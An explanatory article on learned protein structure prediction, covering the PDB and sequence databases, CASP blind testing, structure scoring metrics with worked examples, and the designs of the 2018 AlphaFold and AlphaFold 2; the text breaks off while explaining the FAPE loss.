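# AlphaFold and learned protein structure prediction: how the systems improved from their errors and from new data

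## Protein structures, the data about them and how predictions are scored

AlphaFold is a family of neural networks that predict the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the order of its amino acids. The AI company DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, entered the first version in a public test in 2018. AlphaFold 2 followed in 2020 and AlphaFold 3 in 2024, and other laboratories have built similar systems. A neural network is a computer program whose output depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training means changing the weights until the outputs come close to known answers, which for proteins are structures that laboratories have worked out by experiment. Working out a single structure this way takes months to years, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), the paper that describes AlphaFold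 2.

### Chains, folds and domains

Cells build a protein by linking amino acids end to end into a chain. The twenty standard amino acids share the same backbone piece but have different side chains, which may be bulky or small, charged or oily. Biochemists call an amino acid in a chain a residue and write each kind as a letter, so they can write a protein as a string such as MAKLGSEV, though the string is usually a few hundred letters long.

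Parts of a protein chain coil into helices, other parts lie side by side as flat strands, and these pieces pack together. Their overall arrangement is the protein's fold. Long chains often contain several domains, stretches that each fold into a compact unit, and the links between domains may bend like hinges.

A protein's sequence largely determines its structure. Oily side chains end up in the interior, away from water, while charged ones stay at the surface or sit beside an opposite charge. For most natural sequences, very few arrangements meet these conditions along the whole chain. Around 1960 the biochemist Christian Anfinsen unfolded an enzyme with chemicals, removed them, and found that the enzyme recovered its shape and activity on its own. Some proteins, however, take their shape only around a partner, some switch between shapes, and some stretches of chain never settle into one.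 Jumper and colleagues found that AlphaFold 2 was much less accurate on chains that mostly touch other chains and have few contacts within themselves.

Computing a fold from the forces between atoms is impractical even for proteins of moderate size, though possible in principle, because the simulations take too much computation and the models of the forces are too rough. AlphaFold instead infers the fold mainly from proteins that biologists already know about, with some geometry built into the network.

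### Few structures, many sequences

The Protein Data Bank (PDB) is the public archive of structures found by experiment. It opened in 1971 with seven structures and now holds more than 260,000, according to *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk*, a paper about the archive's American data centre. RCSB PDB's *PDB Statistics* lists 13,583 entries at the end of 2000, 136,160 at the end of 2017 and 247,274 at the end of 2025. X-ray crystallography, which requires a crystal of the protein, produced 53.1% of the structures deposited in 2025, and electron microscopy produced 45.3%, according to RCSB PDB's *Data Deposition/Biocuration Services and Archive Management* (2026).

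The PDB holds far fewer distinct proteins than these totals suggest, because many entries show the same protein again, perhaps with a different drug molecule attached. In 2021 Jumper and colleagues put the number of unique proteins at only around 100,000. The sample is also skewed towards the small, compact, soluble proteins that suit crystallography best. Wankowicz (2025) reports in *Ten rules for a structural bioinformatic analysis* that membrane proteins and flexible or disordered ones account for roughly 20–30% of genes but less than 2% of PDB entries, while drug targets and enzymes are heavily overrepresented. Wankowicz also cautions that every entry is a model fitted to measurements, and that packing inside a crystal can hold a protein in a shape it would not keep in solution. A network trained on the PDB therefore learns to produce the structure most likely to appear in a PDB entry,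 which may not be the protein's shape in a cell.

Sequences are far cheaper to obtain than structures, because machines read DNA quickly and software translates the genes into proteins. How many there are depends on what one counts. UniProt (2026), the main catalogue, has 203 million entries, of which curators have reviewed 574,627 by hand, and its wider archive has 1.05 billion. MGnify (2026) has 1.66 billion distinct sequences from metagenomics, the sequencing of all the DNA in a sample of soil or seawater. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) reports the largest figure, 6.8 billion sequences in the ESM Atlas, which the research institute Biohub released in May 2026. That is about 26,000 sequences for every experimental structure.

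### What an alignment and a template add

A bare sequence cannot serve as a known answer, since nobody has measured the shape that goes with it. It can still be evidence. Software searches the databases for a protein's evolutionary relatives and lines them up position by position, and the result is a multiple sequence alignment (MSA). Here is an invented one:

```
Position     1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8
Target       M A K L G S E V
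Relative A   M S K L G T E V
Relative B   M A E L G T K V
Relative C   M A E L G S K V
Relative D   M T K L G S E V
Relative E   M S E L G N K V
```

Positions 1, 4, 5 and 8 never change. Positions 2 and 6 vary independently of each other. Positions 3 and 7 change together, so that when one has K (lysine, positively charged), the other has E (glutamate, negatively charged). This is probably because the two residues touch. A mutation at only one of them would put two like charges next to each other and weaken the protein, so the proteins that survived are mostly those in which a second mutation restored the opposite charges. In a real chain the two positions might be 200 residues apart, and their contact would then show where the chain must fold back on itself.

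Six sequences would be poor evidence, because relatives also share letters simply by inheriting them from a common ancestor. AlphaFold 2's accuracy fell substantially when the alignment held fewer than about 30 sequences (after down-weighting near-copies), and the gains were small beyond about 100. Jumper and colleagues also reran AlphaFold 2 on their 2020 test proteins with parts of the sequence data missing. Removing the BFD database lowered the mean score by 0.4 points out of 100, removing the MGnify database lowered it by 0.7, and removing both lowered it by 6.1. Most proteins' scores hardly changed in any of these runs, but a few changed by more than 20 points, presumably because almost all their known relatives were in the missing databases.

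A template is a known structure of a related protein that the program takes as an input, and it is more direct evidence. If a relative of the target above were in the PDB, its coordinates would show how far apart positions 3 and 7 lie. For decades this was the standard way to model a protein. Zhang and Skolnick (2004), in *Scoring Function for Automated Assessment of Protein Structure Template Quality*, describe finding a related protein with a known structure and building a full model on it. The weakness of this method is that the target may differ from its relative exactly where it matters. AlphaFold 2 accepts templates along with the alignment but can work without them.

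Both kinds of evidence still matter a great deal. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, December 2026) tested general-purpose AI agents that write and run their own code. The agents predicted structures reasonably well when they could search sequence and structure databases, but their accuracy dropped sharply without the databases.

### CASP, the blind test

Even an honest researcher who already has the true structure can tune a method towards it, by trying ten settings and keeping the one that scores best. The score is then a poor guide to how well the method will predict the next protein. CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, is designed to prevent this. Every two years since 1994, its organisers have asked experimental laboratories for structures that they have just solved, or are about to solve, and have not made public. The organisers release only the sequences. Research groups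 submit their models by a deadline, and independent assessors compare the models with the experimental structures. Under the rules in CASP (2026), assessors may not compete in the part of the test that they judge.

CASP can test predictors on solved structures they have not seen because experimenters usually withhold new structures until publication. In 2025, they asked the PDB to do this for 85.6% of their new entries. The 2024 round, CASP16, used 101 targets and drew 110 research groups, which submitted over 128,000 models (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025, *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*). For the 2026 round, 269 groups registered.

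Blind testing ensures that nobody has seen the target, but a close relative may well have been in a network's training data. The target sets are also small, and their difficulty varies from round to round. Scores for protein complexes rose between 2022 and 2024, but the assessor thought some of the rise might be due to easier targets.

### How close is a prediction?

Structural biologists measure distances in ångströms (Å). One ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. Many scores use one atom per residue, the alpha carbon (Cα) of the backbone. To calculate these scores, a program first shifts and rotates the predicted structure to fit the true one as closely as possible, a step called superposition.

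The oldest of the common scores is the root-mean-square deviation (RMSD). If dᵢ is the distance between the predicted and true positions of atom i after superposition, and there are n atoms, then

RMSD = √( (d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / n ).

A root-mean-square deviation (RMSD) of zero means a perfect match. The calculation squares the distances, so a few large errors can account for most of the result. If 95 residues of a 100-residue protein lie 0.9 Å from their true places and a loose tail of five lies 20 Å away, the RMSD is 4.6 Å, which suggests a mediocre model even though nearly all of it is excellent. Jumper and colleagues therefore reported RMSD over the best-fitting 95% of residues, which in this example is 0.9 Å.

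The global distance test (GDT) counts residues instead. Its usual form, GDT-TS, takes the percentage of residues that a superposition can bring within 1 Å of their true positions, then within 2, 4 and 8 Å, and averages the four percentages. The example scores 95. A stricter version, GDT-HA, uses 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å. A drawback of GDT is that the meaning of a score depends on the size of the protein. Zhang and Skolnick showed that a GDT of 40 is a real success for a chain of 400 residues, but close to what a random structure from the PDB would get for a chain of 40.

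They designed the TM-score to remove that dependence. Each residue contributes a value between 0 and 1 that shrinks smoothly with its error, and for a protein of L residues

TM-score = (1/L) × Σ 1 / (1 + (dᵢ/d₀)²), where d₀ = 1.24 × ∛(L − 15) − 1.8,

with the superposition that makes the sum largest. The yardstick d₀ grows with the protein, from 2.3 Å at 50 residues to 6.4 Å at 300. For the example d₀ is 3.7 Å and the score is 0.90. Two unrelated structures score about 0.17 whatever their size, and at 0.5 or above two structures mostly share a fold, as Blopig (2017), the blog of Oxford's protein informatics group, explains.

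Superposing a model on the true structure causes problems when scoring hinged proteins. If a model has both domains right but the angle between them wrong, the larger domain dominates the fit and the smaller one ends up out of place, so its residues score poorly even though their surroundings are correct. CASP assessors have dealt with this by splitting such proteins into pieces and scoring each piece separately. The local distance difference test (lDDT) avoids the problem because it doesn't use superposition. As Mariani, Biasini and colleagues (2013) define it in *lDDT*, the test takes every pair of atoms in different residues that lie less than 15 Å apart in the true structure and compares their true distance with the predicted one. The score is the average of the fractions of pairs whose distances agree within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å.

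Four residues are enough to do this by hand, with alpha carbons only. Let the true structure be one turn of a helix, and let the prediction be the same stretch pulled partly open:

| Pair of residues | True distance (Å) | Predicted distance (Å) | Difference (Å) | Thresholds met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 0.0 | 4 of 4 |
| 2–3 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 0.0 | 4 of 4 |
| 3–4 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 0.0 | 4 of 4 |
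| 1–3 | 5.5 | 6.1 | 0.6 | 3 of 4 |
| 2–4 | 5.5 | 6.9 | 1.4 | 2 of 4 |
| 1–4 | 5.0 | 8.2 | 3.2 | 1 of 4 |

Three of the six pairs agree within 0.5 Å, four within 1 Å, five within 2 Å and all six within 4 Å. The lDDT is (3/6 + 4/6 + 5/6 + 6/6) / 4 = 0.75, or 75 on the 0-to-100 scale that AlphaFold's developers use. The same table gives a score for each residue. Residue 4 is in pairs 3–4, 2–4 and 1–4, which meet 7 of their 12 thresholds, so it scores 58. Residue 3's pairs meet 11 of 12, so it scores 92. AlphaFold's confidence score, pLDDT, is the network's prediction of this per-residue score.

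A score of 75 in so short a piece overstates the model's accuracy, because neighbouring alpha carbons along a chain are almost always 3.8 Å apart. Even models with the wrong fold score above zero, and Mariani and colleagues found a median lDDT of 0.20 (20 out of 100) for models built on the fold of an unrelated protein. A mirror image keeps every distance the same, so lDDT calculated on alpha carbons alone cannot detect a structure with the wrong handedness.

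All these scores treat the experimental structure as the truth, so experimental uncertainty limits how accurate a prediction can be shown to be. Kryshtafovych and colleagues judged that predictions for most single proteins in the 2024 round had already roughly reached that limit.

### Training, overfitting and the cut-off date

During training, a program runs the network on a protein from the PDB, compares the predicted structure with the deposited one, and computes a single number, the loss, that measures how wrong the prediction is. The program then changes every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss and moves on to the next example. AlphaFold 2 went through around 10 million examples in its main round of training, so the same proteins came up many times.

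A network with enough weights and enough repetition can lower its training loss by memorising particular structures instead of learning rules that apply to others. This is called overfitting. Developers can detect it only by testing the network on proteins outside the training data, so they set a cut-off date, train only on structures released up to that day, and test on later ones. AlphaFold 2's cut-off was 30 April 2018, and more than two-fifths of the structures now in the PDB are newer than that.

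Testing only on structures released after a cut-off date is not enough to make a test fair, because laboratories keep depositing near-copies of old structures. Jumper and colleagues grouped the later sequences at 40% identity and kept one chain from each group to remove repeats within the test set. For their main accuracy figure, they also excluded any protein too similar to one with a structure from before the cut-off. Complexes need the same care, because the surfaces where their components touch may also be near-copies. *AI-Driven De Novo Binder Design* warns that near-duplicate interfaces in both the training and test data inflate the measured performance.

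### Four ways to improve

The claim that AlphaFold improves from its errors and from new data can refer to four different processes. The clearest is the training loop, in which the network predicts a structure, a loss function measures the error, and the network is adjusted to reduce that error. This is possible only because the correct structure has already been determined.

Recycling takes place after training, when the network predicts the structure of a new protein. The network's output goes back in as input for another pass. The weights don't change, so the network retains nothing from one protein to the next. Nobody knows the true structure at this point, so the error can't be measured, but the draft structure can come to fit the evidence better. *Protein modeling in the AlphaFold era* (2023), a teaching text, gives an example in which the alignment suggests that residues A and B touch.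 A model with A and B in contact also brings C and D close together, and a second look at the alignment may confirm that C and D vary together too.

In self-distillation, developers train a new network partly on the confident predictions of an earlier copy. No laboratory has checked these predictions, so the new network can learn from confident mistakes as if they were correct.

Retraining on new data adds outside information. Developers train again on a later copy of the PDB or a larger collection of sequences, which produces a new model with a new cut-off date.

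A released model's weights are fixed, so collecting its wrong predictions does not change it. Its predictions may still improve over time because its inputs do. At prediction time, AlphaFold 2 searched for templates in a copy of the PDB from May 2020, two years after its training cut-off. The same network may predict a protein more accurately than it did the year before if a laboratory has since deposited the structure of a related protein, or if a survey of seawater has added a hundred sequences to the protein's alignment.

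### What counts as a novel protein

Tests on novel proteins should show whether a network has learned rules or memorised examples, but "novel" can mean three things. One is that the protein has few known relatives, so its alignment contains few sequences. This is often true of proteins from viruses and parasites, which the organisers of the 2026 CASP round specifically requested.

A protein can also be novel because its fold is absent from the training data. This is separate from having few known relatives, since a viral protein with no detectable relatives may have a very common fold, and a protein with a new fold may belong to a family with thousands of known sequences. New folds currently seem to be the lesser difficulty. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that predictors missed no target's fold in 2024. However, that round included very few proteins with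 thin alignments, so it provides little evidence about how well predictors handle proteins with few known relatives.

Finally, the training data may lack a particular shape or partner of a well-studied protein, such as a second form that nobody had captured before or a drug molecule unlike any in the PDB. Antibodies are the standard hard case because an antibody and the molecule it binds have not evolved together over millions of years, so no alignment pairs changes in one with changes in the other. In the 2024 round, even the most successful group did poorly on three of the eight targets of this type.

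## 2018: the first AlphaFold predicts distances between residues

### Simulation, fragments and contact maps

Before 2018, biologists who wanted to predict a structure without a template could start from the physics of the chain or from its evolutionary history. In the physical approach, a program repeatedly changes the arrangement of the chain and estimates its energy, looking for the arrangement with the lowest energy. This search is slow, relies on rough models of the forces, and has an enormous number of possible arrangements to explore. According to *Enhancing fragment-based protein structure prediction by customising fragment cardinality*, searches tend to stop at a local minimum, an arrangement with lower energy than similar arrangements but not the lowest of all.

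Programs such as Rosetta narrowed the search through fragment assembly. They build a chain from short pieces of known structures, change one piece at a time, and mostly keep the changes that improve the score. A single search takes many thousands of changes, and researchers have to repeat it many times.

The evolutionary approach starts from positions that change together in an alignment, like positions 3 and 7 in the invented example above. But positions can change together without touching. If residue 3 touches residue 7 and residue 7 touches residue 12, then 3 and 12 will also tend to change together. Fitting one statistical model to all the positions at once corrects for this, because the direct links then account for the indirect ones. AlQuraishi (2019), in *AlphaFold at CASP13*, traces the method to a 1999 paper by Lapedes and colleagues, who could test it only in simulation because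 sequence databases were still too small. Between 2009 and 2013 several groups made it work on real proteins, including that of David Jones, who wrote the program PSICOV and later advised DeepMind on AlphaFold.

These programs produced a contact map, a table with a yes or no for each pair of residues. By convention, two residues are in contact if their beta carbons, the first carbon atoms of their side chains, lie within 8 Å of each other. A second program then looked for a way to fold the chain that satisfied the contacts. Contact maps helped to end about ten years of little progress in CASP's template-free category. However, the alignments often had to contain 100,000 to a million sequences, and a contact map gives no distance for pairs that aren't in contact.

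From about 2017, researchers passed the whole table of co-variation scores through deep neural networks of the kind that recognise images, and the predicted contacts became more accurate. In 2018 Jinbo Xu changed the program RaptorX to predict distances instead of contacts. For each pair of residues, RaptorX gave the probability that the distance fell within each of a series of ranges, such as 10% for 4 to 4.5 Å. AlQuraishi found that this seemingly simple change had a surprisingly large effect. *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem* lists three entrants in CASP13 in 2018 that used deep networks to predict distances: RaptorX-Contact, DMPfold and AlphaFold.

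### A distance distribution for every pair

*Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning* (Senior, Evans and colleagues, 2020) describes how the first AlphaFold worked. The system took as input the protein's sequence and statistics from its alignment, and used no templates. Most of the input was co-variation parameters, 484 for each pair of residues.

For a protein of L residues, the inputs form an L × L table, which a program can treat as an image with one pixel for each pair of residues. The network was convolutional, so each layer recalculated every cell from the cells around it. Some layers skipped over cells to reach further, which spread information quickly across the table. Neighbouring cells are informative because parts of the chain are fairly rigid. For example, if two stretches are clearly helices, a single contact between them strongly limits the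 distances between all their other residues. The network had 220 blocks of layers and 21 million weights, according to *Deep Learning distance, torsion and score predictions for de novo structure modelling*, a set of slides about CASP13 by Evans, Jumper and colleagues.

For each pair of residues, the network divided the range from 2 to 22 Å into 64 equal bins and gave each bin a probability. DeepMind called the full table of these distributions a distogram, short for distance histogram. During training, the loss for a pair was the negative logarithm of the probability in the bin that contained the true distance. A probability of 0.5 there gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.05 gives 3.0. Because a narrow distribution in the wrong place gives a large loss, a broad one is safer when the evidence is weak. In the trained network, narrower distributions tended to be more accurate.

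The training set contained only 29,427 domains, which is few for a network of this size. Senior and colleagues therefore trained on squares of 64 by 64 residues, cut from the distance table at random positions, so that one protein could supply thousands of different examples. They also computed the input statistics from random halves of each alignment. To check that the network had not just memorised its examples, they kept each superfamily, a group of domains with a common ancestor, entirely in either the training set or the test set.

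### From distances to a structure

AlphaFold's second stage turned each distribution into a potential, a function that is low at the distances the evidence favours and high elsewhere. For one pair of residues at distance d,

V(d) = −ln( P(d) / P_ref(d) ).

P is the distribution from the main network. P_ref comes from a smaller network that received no sequence or alignment, only facts such as the length of the protein. P_ref describes how far apart two residues usually are when nothing more is known about them.

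Take one pair in an invented protein, with four wide bins in place of the 64:

| Distance (Å) | P | P_ref | −ln P | V = −ln(P/P_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–8 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 1.20 | −1.79 |
| 8–12 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.92 | −0.98 |
| 12–16 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.61 | 0.41 |
| 16–20 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 2.30 | 1.61 |

Including the reference moves the lowest value from 8–12 Å, the most probable range, to 4–8 Å, because the sequence and alignment make that range six times as likely as it would otherwise be. The program adds up thousands of pairs, so without this correction it would count the general tendency of residues to lie far apart again with every pair. If the sequence and alignment hold no information about a pair, P equals P_ref, V is zero at every distance, and the pair has no influence on the fold.

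The program then drew a smooth curve through the values, which gives the potential a slope at every distance. Moving the example pair from 14 Å apart to 10 Å lowers V from 0.41 to −0.98, so the slope pulls the two residues together.

The program calculated the total potential by summing V over all pairs and adding two smaller terms, one for the network's predicted backbone angles and one, from Rosetta, that penalises overlapping atoms. It described the chain by two rotation angles per residue, from which it could calculate the distance between any two residues. One CASP13 target with 155 residues therefore had 310 angles and 11,935 pairs. The program used gradient descent to calculate which way to turn each angle to lower the total, turned all the angles slightly, and repeated the process. The structure usually settled after a few hundred steps. The final structure depended on the starting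 angles, so DeepMind ran 5,000 descents for each chain, most of them from disturbed copies of the best structures so far, and took the structure with the lowest potential.

The distance term accounted for nearly all the accuracy. On 377 test domains the average TM-score was about 0.64, and without the distance term it fell to 0.27, not far above the 0.17 typical of unrelated structures. Removing the angle term, the overlap penalty or the reference correction made only a slight difference. The small effect of the reference correction is a little surprising, since Evans, Jumper and colleagues had listed it as important in *De novo protein folding using statistical potentials from deep learning*, another set of slides about CASP13.

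### The result in CASP13

DeepMind was one of 98 groups in CASP13. The assessors divided the targets into 104 domains, of which 31 had no known related structure and another 12 were borderline. AlphaFold reached a TM-score of at least 0.7 on 24 of these 43 domains, and the next best method did so on 14. The assessors ranked groups by summed z-scores, which measure how far each result lies above the average of all groups. AlphaFold's total was 68.3 and the runner-up's was 48.2. On the other 61 domains, which had a known related structure, AlphaFold ranked fourth on each group's first model and first on the best of each group's five models, although it used no templates.

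Most of these models had roughly the right shape but were well short of experimental accuracy. *Protein structure prediction using multiple deep neural networks* gives an average GDT-TS of 61.4 on the 43 domains, only 11 of which scored 70 or higher. "We were far below what experimentalists needed to trust it," said John Jumper, who later led the AlphaFold 2 team, in a lecture that Mihai reports in *Folding Into Greatness* (2025). AlphaFold led the next team by around six GDT points, according to MIT Technology Review's *DeepMind’s protein-folding AI has solved a 50-year-old grand challenge of biology* (2020). AlQuraishi calculated that template-free prediction had improved at roughly twice its recent rate, and thought the average GDT-TS could conceivably reach about 85 in five years if this continued. The other groups had also improved since 2016, as more of them took up deep learning.

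Gradient descent accounts for only part of AlphaFold's score. Midway through the round, DeepMind discovered that it worked. The earlier submissions came from two fragment-assembly systems that used the same kind of distance predictions. Senior and colleagues later ran gradient descent on the earlier targets too, and it beat fragment assembly in every category of difficulty.

### What the design could not do

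AlphaFold needed good alignments. DeepMind tested the network on 27 template-free domains from the 2016 round, checking its highest-ranked contacts between residues far apart in the chain. About 51% of these contacts were real, compared with only 14% when the network had no alignment data. Replacing the data from before the 2016 round with the latest data improved the result by roughly 4%, an early case of improvement from new data alone.

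The network also predicted each pair's distance separately, so its predictions could contradict one another. Suppose the most probable distances are 5 Å between residues A and B, 5 Å between B and C, and 15 Å between A and C. No three points in space fit these distances, so the folding step could only find a compromise. The network couldn't check the whole protein for such conflicts, because it processed the table in squares of 64 by 64 residues. DeepMind also listed as a fault that AlphaFold's alternative models of a protein often resembled one another even when they were wrong, so agreement among them was a poor sign of accuracy.

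A more basic limitation was that AlphaFold could not learn from errors in its finished structures. During training, gradient descent adjusted the network's weights to reduce the loss on distances. During folding, it adjusted the angles of one chain to reduce the potential, while the weights stayed fixed. If a finished structure had a domain in the wrong place, DeepMind could measure the error, but the training procedure could not use it to adjust the weights. The network learned only from errors in distances, which are an imperfect substitute. The loss treated all pairs of residues alike, although a few pairs between two domains may decide how the whole protein packs together.

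DeepMind had tried one way of learning from whole structures. For one of the fragment-assembly systems, it trained a second network to predict the GDT-TS of a candidate structure. This network helped choose between candidates, but its scores did not change the distance predictions.

In CASP13, the accuracy of a distogram correlated at 0.92 with the accuracy of the structure built from it, both measured by a form of lDDT. The folding step mostly reproduced the network's predictions, including their errors. Better searching would therefore probably have gained little, and further progress depended on better predictions from the network.

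*Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* contrasts this patchwork, in which developers optimise each step separately, with end-to-end training, which uses the error in the final structure to adjust all the weights together. This requires every step from sequence to coordinates to be differentiable, so that a program can calculate how a small change in any weight would alter the result. AlQuraishi and, separately, Ingraham and colleagues had already built such systems, but in 2019 these could not yet compete with the best methods based on co-evolution.

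### Starting again

*Protein tertiary structure modeling driven by deep learning and contact distance prediction*, from another CASP13 team, called distance prediction the key direction for the field and proposed much finer distance bins. DeepMind at first tried to build on its 2018 system but eventually stopped making progress, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind’s AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures*.

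Jumper (2024), in *Building chemical and biological intuition into protein structure prediction*, the slides of his Nobel lecture, recounts that after the first AlphaFold the team spent time predicting structures without any evolutionary data. The team wanted to work out how to build physics into the network, and the exercise also forced them to throw away their highly tuned systems. This work produced a structure module, a network that outputs a structure directly. Around October 2018 the team fed the old system's distograms into this module instead of using the potential and gradient descent. The results were about 2 GDT points worse than those of the published AlphaFold, but Jumper took them as strong evidence that end-to-end prediction would work, because a new, untuned network had almost matched the whole folding procedure.

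The team then also rebuilt how the system processed evolutionary data, replacing the convolutional network with one designed around the rows and columns of an alignment. Jumper reports that the new network was better than the earlier work almost immediately. By 2020 so little of the old system remained that Jumper and colleagues called AlphaFold 2 a completely different model.

David Baker's group used some ideas from the 2018 design in a system called trRosetta. Baker told MIT Technology Review that trRosetta came a "very distant second" to AlphaFold 2 in the 2020 round. The two systems differed in too many ways for this result to isolate the effect of end-to-end training.

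## 2020: how AlphaFold 2 builds a structure and revises it

AlphaFold 2 replaced the separate stages of the 2018 system with a single network that predicts atom positions from an alignment. A trunk of 48 Evoformer blocks computes how the residues relate to one another, and a structure module then places the residues in space. The program runs the whole network several times on each protein, feeding results from each pass into the next.

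ORF8, a 106-residue protein from SARS-CoV-2, was a target in the 2020 CASP round. Though short, it was among the hardest targets for AlphaFold 2, which makes it a good protein to follow through the network.

### Two tables

For ORF8, the trunk works on two tables. The MSA representation has a row for each sequence in the alignment and a column for each of the 106 residues. The pair representation has a row and a column for each residue, giving 11,236 cells, one for each ordered pair. Every cell in both tables holds a list of numbers, called features. Training, rather than a programmer, determines what each feature stands for. A cell in the pair representation may come to encode how far apart two residues are, but turning its features into a distance takes a further calculation.

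*The Annotated AlphaFold2* (Hayduk, 2026) explains the network alongside a small working copy of it. At the start, the MSA representation contains the letters of the alignment and some statistics about near-copies of each sequence. For each pair of amino acids, the pair representation contains only their types and their separation along the chain, capped at 32 places. If templates are available, the program adds distances from up to four of them.

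The program puts only a few hundred sequences in the MSA representation, because processing a large alignment there would take too much computation. Before that, a smaller set of blocks that needs less computation processes thousands of the remaining sequences and adds the information it extracts to the pair representation.

### How the tables exchange information

Each of the 48 Evoformer blocks updates the MSA representation and then the pair representation. All the blocks have the same design, but each has its own weights.

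The main operation is attention, in which a cell takes in a weighted average of information from other cells, and the network calculates the weights afresh for every input. A block first applies attention along each row of the MSA representation, so that residues in the same sequence exchange information. The weight that residue i gives to residue j is proportional to

exp( qᵢ·kⱼ / √c + bᵢⱼ ).

Here qᵢ and kⱼ are lists of c numbers that the network computes from the two residues' cells, and their product is large when the lists match. The bias bᵢⱼ comes from the pair representation. Suppose residue 20 matches residues 45 and 80 equally well, but the bias is 0 for residue 45 and 2 for residue 80. If there were no other residues, residue 80 would get 88% of the weight. The block uses the same biases for every sequence in the alignment, which makes sense because related proteins usually share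 a fold.

The block then applies attention down each column, so the cell for residue 20 in one sequence takes in information from residue 20 in the others. After that, a small network processes each cell separately.

Information passes the other way through a step called the outer product mean. For each pair of residues, the block multiplies the features of one by the features of the other within each sequence, then averages the products over all the sequences. The invented alignment from the first section shows why this picks up co-variation. If lysine (K) counts as +1 and glutamate (E) as −1, after their charges, the product for positions 3 and 7 is −1 in all six sequences, so the average is −1. Positions 2 and 6 vary independently. If the target's letter at each position counts as +1 and any other letter as −1, their average product is 0.33, and in a large alignment it would tend towards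 zero. The real network uses learned features and keeps the whole grid of products for each pair instead of a single number.

Earlier systems extracted pair information from the alignment once, at the beginning. AlphaFold 2 does this in every block. If the pair representation begins to indicate a contact between two helices, the biases change, and the next block processes the same alignment with more weight on the residues in those helices. The result may strengthen or weaken the evidence for the contact.

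### Triangles

The distances that the 2018 network predicted could contradict one another. For a table of distances to describe a three-dimensional object, the distances among any three residues must satisfy the triangle inequality, which means that none is greater than the sum of the other two. Larger groups must meet further conditions.

The Evoformer therefore updates each pair of residues from the other two sides of the triangles it belongs to. For residues i and j, one of these updates is

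change in zᵢⱼ = gᵢⱼ × Linear( Σₖ aᵢₖ × bⱼₖ ).

The entry zᵢⱼ is the pair's list of features, and the sum runs over every residue k in the chain. The lists a and b are two adjusted copies of the pair representation. "Linear" stands for a learned weighted sum, and the numbers in g, each between 0 and 1, control how much of the change is applied. In a much simplified version, a and b would hold a 1 for each pair in contact and a 0 for every other pair. The sum would then count the residues that touch both i and j, and a high count would be good evidence that i and j are close together.

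A second version of the update uses the entries for (k, i) and (k, j) instead, since the pair representation stores the two directions separately. Two attention steps follow. In one, the pair (i, j) takes in information from every pair (i, k), with a bias from the third side, (j, k). The other does the same for pairs that end at j.

These steps take a lot of computation because each pair of residues has to be combined with every possible third residue, so doubling the length of a chain multiplies the work by eight. Hayduk calculates that one multiplicative update takes about 2 billion multiplications for a chain of 256 residues, and each block contains two of these updates. Jumper and colleagues developed the multiplicative update as a replacement for triangle attention that needs less computation. They found that a network with either one alone could reach high accuracy, but that using both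 was better.

AlphaFold 2's updates make it easy for the three sides of a triangle to affect one another, and the network learns during training how they should do so. The updates don't force the distances to obey the triangle inequality. AlQuraishi (2021), in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper*, contrasts this with earlier attempts, including some by AlQuraishi's own group, to impose the inequality mathematically.

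### From the tables to a structure

After the last Evoformer block, the program keeps only the first row of the MSA representation, the row for ORF8 itself, and passes it to the structure module with the pair representation. The other sequences have no further direct role because the Evoformer blocks have already transferred their information to these two inputs.

The structure module treats each residue as a small rigid body made of three backbone atoms: the nitrogen, the alpha carbon and the next carbon along. A frame T = (R, t) describes where this body is and which way it faces. The vector t gives the position of the alpha carbon, and R is a rotation. If an atom has position x relative to the residue, its position in the whole protein is

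T∘x = Rx + t.

The inverse, T⁻¹, converts a position in the protein back into a position relative to the residue, such as "6 Å ahead and 3 Å up".

All 106 frames start at the same point and face the same way. The module then moves them in eight rounds, using the same weights each time. It does not keep the chain connected, and Jumper and colleagues call the loose frames a "residue gas". The 2018 program described a chain by its backbone angles, so a small turn in the middle moved everything after it. With loose frames, the network can correct one part of the protein without moving the rest, and it doesn't have to solve the difficult problem of making both ends of a loop meet after every move.

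In each round, the residues first exchange information through invariant point attention. The score that determines how much residue i takes in from residue j has three parts:

score = feature match + pair bias − γ Σₚ ‖Tᵢ∘qᵢₚ − Tⱼ∘kⱼₚ‖².

The first two parts work as they do in the Evoformer. For the third, each residue produces several points in its own frame, and the network uses the frames to place the points in the common space. The score falls with the squared distance between the points q of residue i and the points k of residue j, and the learned number γ sets how steeply it falls. Residues that are close together in the current structure therefore tend to exchange the most information. But at the start of the first round all the frames coincide, so their positions don't indicate which residues belong together, and the network has to rely on information from the trunk.

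The attention is "invariant" because rotating or shifting the entire protein leaves every distance between these points unchanged. The network therefore does not need to learn separately to recognize a helix in each orientation.

The module then calculates six numbers for each residue, three for a small turn and three for a small shift. It applies both in the residue's own frame, so a shift of 1 Å along the third axis moves the residue 1 Å in whatever direction that axis currently points. If all six numbers are zero, the residue stays where it is.

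After the final round, small networks predict the angles of the side chains, and the program uses these to calculate the positions of the remaining atoms. Some bonds between neighbouring residues may still have impossible lengths or angles. A penalty late in training discourages such errors, and a separate program based on a model of atomic forces repairs those that remain. The fold is already settled before this repair, and Jumper and colleagues found that the repair did not improve the GDT or lDDT scores.

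### Measuring the error from every residue

The main loss in training is the frame-aligned point error (FAPE). It measures how far each atom is from its true position as seen from each residue in turn. Apart from a tiny constant that keeps the calculation stable, the formula for the backbone is

FAPE = (1 / 10 Å) × average over all i and j of min( eᵢⱼ, 10 Å ),

where eᵢⱼ = ‖ Tᵢ⁻¹∘xⱼ − (Tᵢ*)⁻¹∘xⱼ* ‖.

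Tᵢ is the predicted frame of residue i, and xⱼ is the predicted position of atom j. Asterisks mark the same quantities in the true structure. Capping the error at 10 Å is called clamping.

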